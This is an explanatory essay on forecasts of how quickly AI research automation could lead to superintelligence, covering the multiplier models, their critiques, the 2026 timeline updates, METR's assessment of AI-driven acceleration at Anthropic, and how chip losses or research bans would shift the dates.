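| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 4.6 months | 1.9 months |
| Total | 23 months | 10 months |

The formula reproduces the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation for the last two steps. Their median for the first step is 0.3 years, a little shorter than the formula's, because they gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Their median for all the steps together was about a year.

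The method fits 118 human-only years into less than one calendar year, so its dates are very sensitive to the multipliers. Halving every multiplier would double every duration in the table.

### Where the numbers came from

The four-year estimate is based on a judgement about what a superhuman coder might lack. If it only needed new training exercises, humans might take two years to supply them, but they might take about five if it needed much more computing power or a scientific advance.

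The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI would match a median company researcher after about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 level, and the best researcher after five more. That second jump raises the total research ever done from about 10 years' worth to 15, a factor of 1.5. They treated the next jump as twice as large, so it multiplies the total by $1.5^2$, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19. Davidson's forecast also assumes that equal percentage increases in total research bring equal progress.

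AI 2027 gives an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the step with a median of 19 years, and 2.4 to a million years for the last step. Its forecasters thought the top of the second range was probably too high.

The multipliers are based on even less evidence. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that writing code would become about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. They then listed ways in which faster coding could save experimental compute, such as catching bugs before a run starts. Their guesses for the individual savings combined to 5.8, and they settled on 5.

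The same approach gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected because it felt too high. They used surveys instead, including a poll of six AI safety researchers about having less compute and answers from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Two calculations from such surveys gave 24 and 26, but their agreement is weak support because both used the same estimate of how much more the best researchers achieve. If breaking research into parts overstates the multiplier for a superhuman researcher by that much, the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder may also be too high, as they acknowledged.

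### Steps that stay slow

Critics applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share $1-u$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{u + (1-u)/k}$$

times faster. If 10% of the work stays at its old speed, the total can never exceed 10, however large $k$ is.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that researchers don't have to repeat the same list of tasks. An AI with much better judgement would choose more useful experiments, and could more than double progress even if each experiment took as long to run as before.

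That is correct, but it makes their higher multipliers depend on research judgement. With 10% of the work still at human speed, each experiment must be worth at least 2.5 times as much as before to reach a multiplier of 25, and at least 25 times as much to reach 250. Their eight respondents put the gap in judgement between a company's median and best researchers at about 3.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland believed AI could eventually exceed the best humans by more than 1,000 times, but nobody has measured research judgement above the human range.

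### titotal's critique

The takeoff forecast took the date of the superhuman coder from the scenario. A separate timelines model estimated that date, partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend. In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of that model.

One target was the model's faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, all the later ones together take

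$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10d$$

months. With a first doubling of five months, for example, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whatever its starting value. The curve therefore produces an early date even if current AI is far less capable than METR found. titotal also argued that there was little evidence for such a curve.

The forecasters answer that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards one day, but it doesn't show that it will do so soon. In the 2025 model, assuming an ordinary exponential moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028.

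### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, replaced both forecasts with a single model. It no longer estimates a block of human-only years and divides by a multiplier. It calculates the speed of research from three inputs that change over time:

- coding labour, both human and AI, which determines how quickly the company can set up experiments
- experimental compute, which limits how many it can run
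- research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, which determines how much each is worth

Research effort is roughly the number of experiments multiplied by their average value. A version of the ideas equation gives how much that effort improves algorithms. Better algorithms and more training compute produce better AI, which then provides more coding labour and better research taste for the next round.

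The model's main milestone is the automated coder, which can replace all of a company's human coders. Once coding is automated, further improvements in coding help less and less because experiments are short of compute. Progress then depends mainly on research taste. With Lifland's median inputs, improvements in taste alone would not produce runaway growth, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. But in 38% of the new model's simulations, the doublings also got faster.

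For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median inputs gave December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's January 2027.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute counted as an input | 1 year |

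The largest change corrected two mistakes. The old model treated a permanent doubling of research effort as a permanent doubling of the rate at which algorithms improve. If ideas get harder to find, the extra speed fades, as Jones found for economies. The old model also contained a bug that overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder. Fixing the bug accounted for about half of the reduction in those early speed-ups, and choosing a less optimistic curve accounted for the rest.

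### From 2031 back to 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which seemed to support later dates. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%, and forecasts had already begun to shift toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

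Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also partly accepted the problem with time horizons. Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They now preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies, and to extrapolate that speedup to the level of an automated coder.

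The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

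| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the recent speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's contribution per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

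Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The February date is the weakest. Before November, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by then. Keeping only the few runs that match is sensible if the model is right and something unlikely happened. But the model may be wrong, in which case those runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Adding a second condition, a smaller speed-up in May 2026, moved the date later.

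### Measuring the speed-up

The main reason for the change was an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main finding, that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

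METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of a 90% increase is 72%, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

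METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers.

The 1.7 multiplier is not directly comparable with those from 2025, because it covers all progress in capabilities, including the part due to larger training runs, while the earlier multipliers cover only algorithms. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and compute growth did not change, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast. That would be about half the fivefold speed-up expected from a superhuman coder.

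Researchers must be working even faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster, starting from a rough doubling in the pace of overall progress. Algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

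In October, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but they did so in informal polls by reacting to Slack messages with emojis. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The amount of code merged is not a much better measure. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

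Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR ruled out training compute but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. If Anthropic did this, other causes would still have to speed progress up about 1.5-fold to reach 1.9-fold overall, so AI help could remain important.

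Tadepalli also tests the staff reports by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. This implies that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. But the comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so it understates the gain over working without AI.

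A doubled rate of progress can have other causes. Epoch AI finds that growth in its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when companies began to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI was doing far less research then. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so that acceleration doesn't explain the latest one, but a new training method could have a similar effect.

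AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic noticeably, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the speed-up of overall progress is closer to 1.2-fold or 1.7-fold. The difference matters a great deal to a forecast for 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year, but that earlier expectation doesn't settle the question.

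### Google DeepMind's conflicting accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

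Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression the next month. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. Google DeepMind released new models between them, and AI's contribution may have grown. That contribution could also have grown while the index stayed steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, so the October measurements are better evidence of the multiplier's size.

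Tadepalli also sees Google DeepMind's strong results this autumn as evidence against a very large multiplier. If AI help were the main factor in which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind instead of catching up. Google's supply of chips could, however, have made up for a smaller multiplier.

### The step from AI research to everything else

Even a large multiplier for AI research might not bring superintelligence quickly. Benchmarks mostly measure tasks with clear answers, but a researcher must also judge whether a better score will lead to a more useful system. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) alters the November model so that this judgement improves only a sixth as fast as the model's research taste, per year of progress at the 2025 pace. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything then arrives in February 2029, compared with June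 2027 if both improve at the faster rate. The slower rate is an assumption, but the comparison shows that the forecast depends on a skill that is very hard to test.

### Losing data centres

The dates above don't account for a war that interrupts the research. Cutting off new chips from Taiwan would not change the dates in the April 2025 takeoff forecast, because it holds compute constant, but would delay them in the AI Futures Model and the model of slower compute growth. Destroying existing data centres would delay research in all the models.

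The damage would be greater once AI did the research, because the same chips would run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Suppose that labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra does, and that a company always splits its chips between them in the same ratio.

| Chips lost | Fall in research input with human researchers | Fall with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 50% |
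| 90% | 68% | 90% |

If a company loses a distant data centre, its human researchers can keep working with fewer experiments, but AI researchers running on the lost chips stop. The company could keep its AI researchers running by moving other chips away from experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the leading company to need only 5% of its chips to run an AI workforce. If it lost 90% of its chips, it could run that whole workforce on half of the remainder, leaving about 5% of its original computing power for everything else.

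A year in which all research stops means losing 5 human-only years of progress if it happens at the superhuman coder stage, 25 at the superhuman researcher stage and 250 at the next stage. If the AI survives and resumes at full speed, the calendar delay is still one year in each case. The larger numbers matter if a rival keeps doing research, or if people have to finish the work without AI.

Suppose a company is halfway between two milestones when a government bans AI from doing research. The company keeps its human researchers and enough chips for them to work at the old human-only rate.

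| Halfway between | Time left with AI | Time left without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher | 6 weeks | 2 years |
| Superhuman and superintelligent AI researcher | 4 weeks | 9.5 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence | 2 weeks | 47.5 years |

The later the ban comes, the longer it delays the next milestone. The real delay could be even longer if the company had already let its human researchers go, since it would have to hire and train new ones.

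AIs that do research should also be easier to replace than the scientists Germany dismissed in 1933. If a copy of the trained model survives anywhere, the company can restart its best researchers as soon as it has chips, without recruiting new leading scientists or waiting for students to qualify. However, it might have to wait years for a chip factory.
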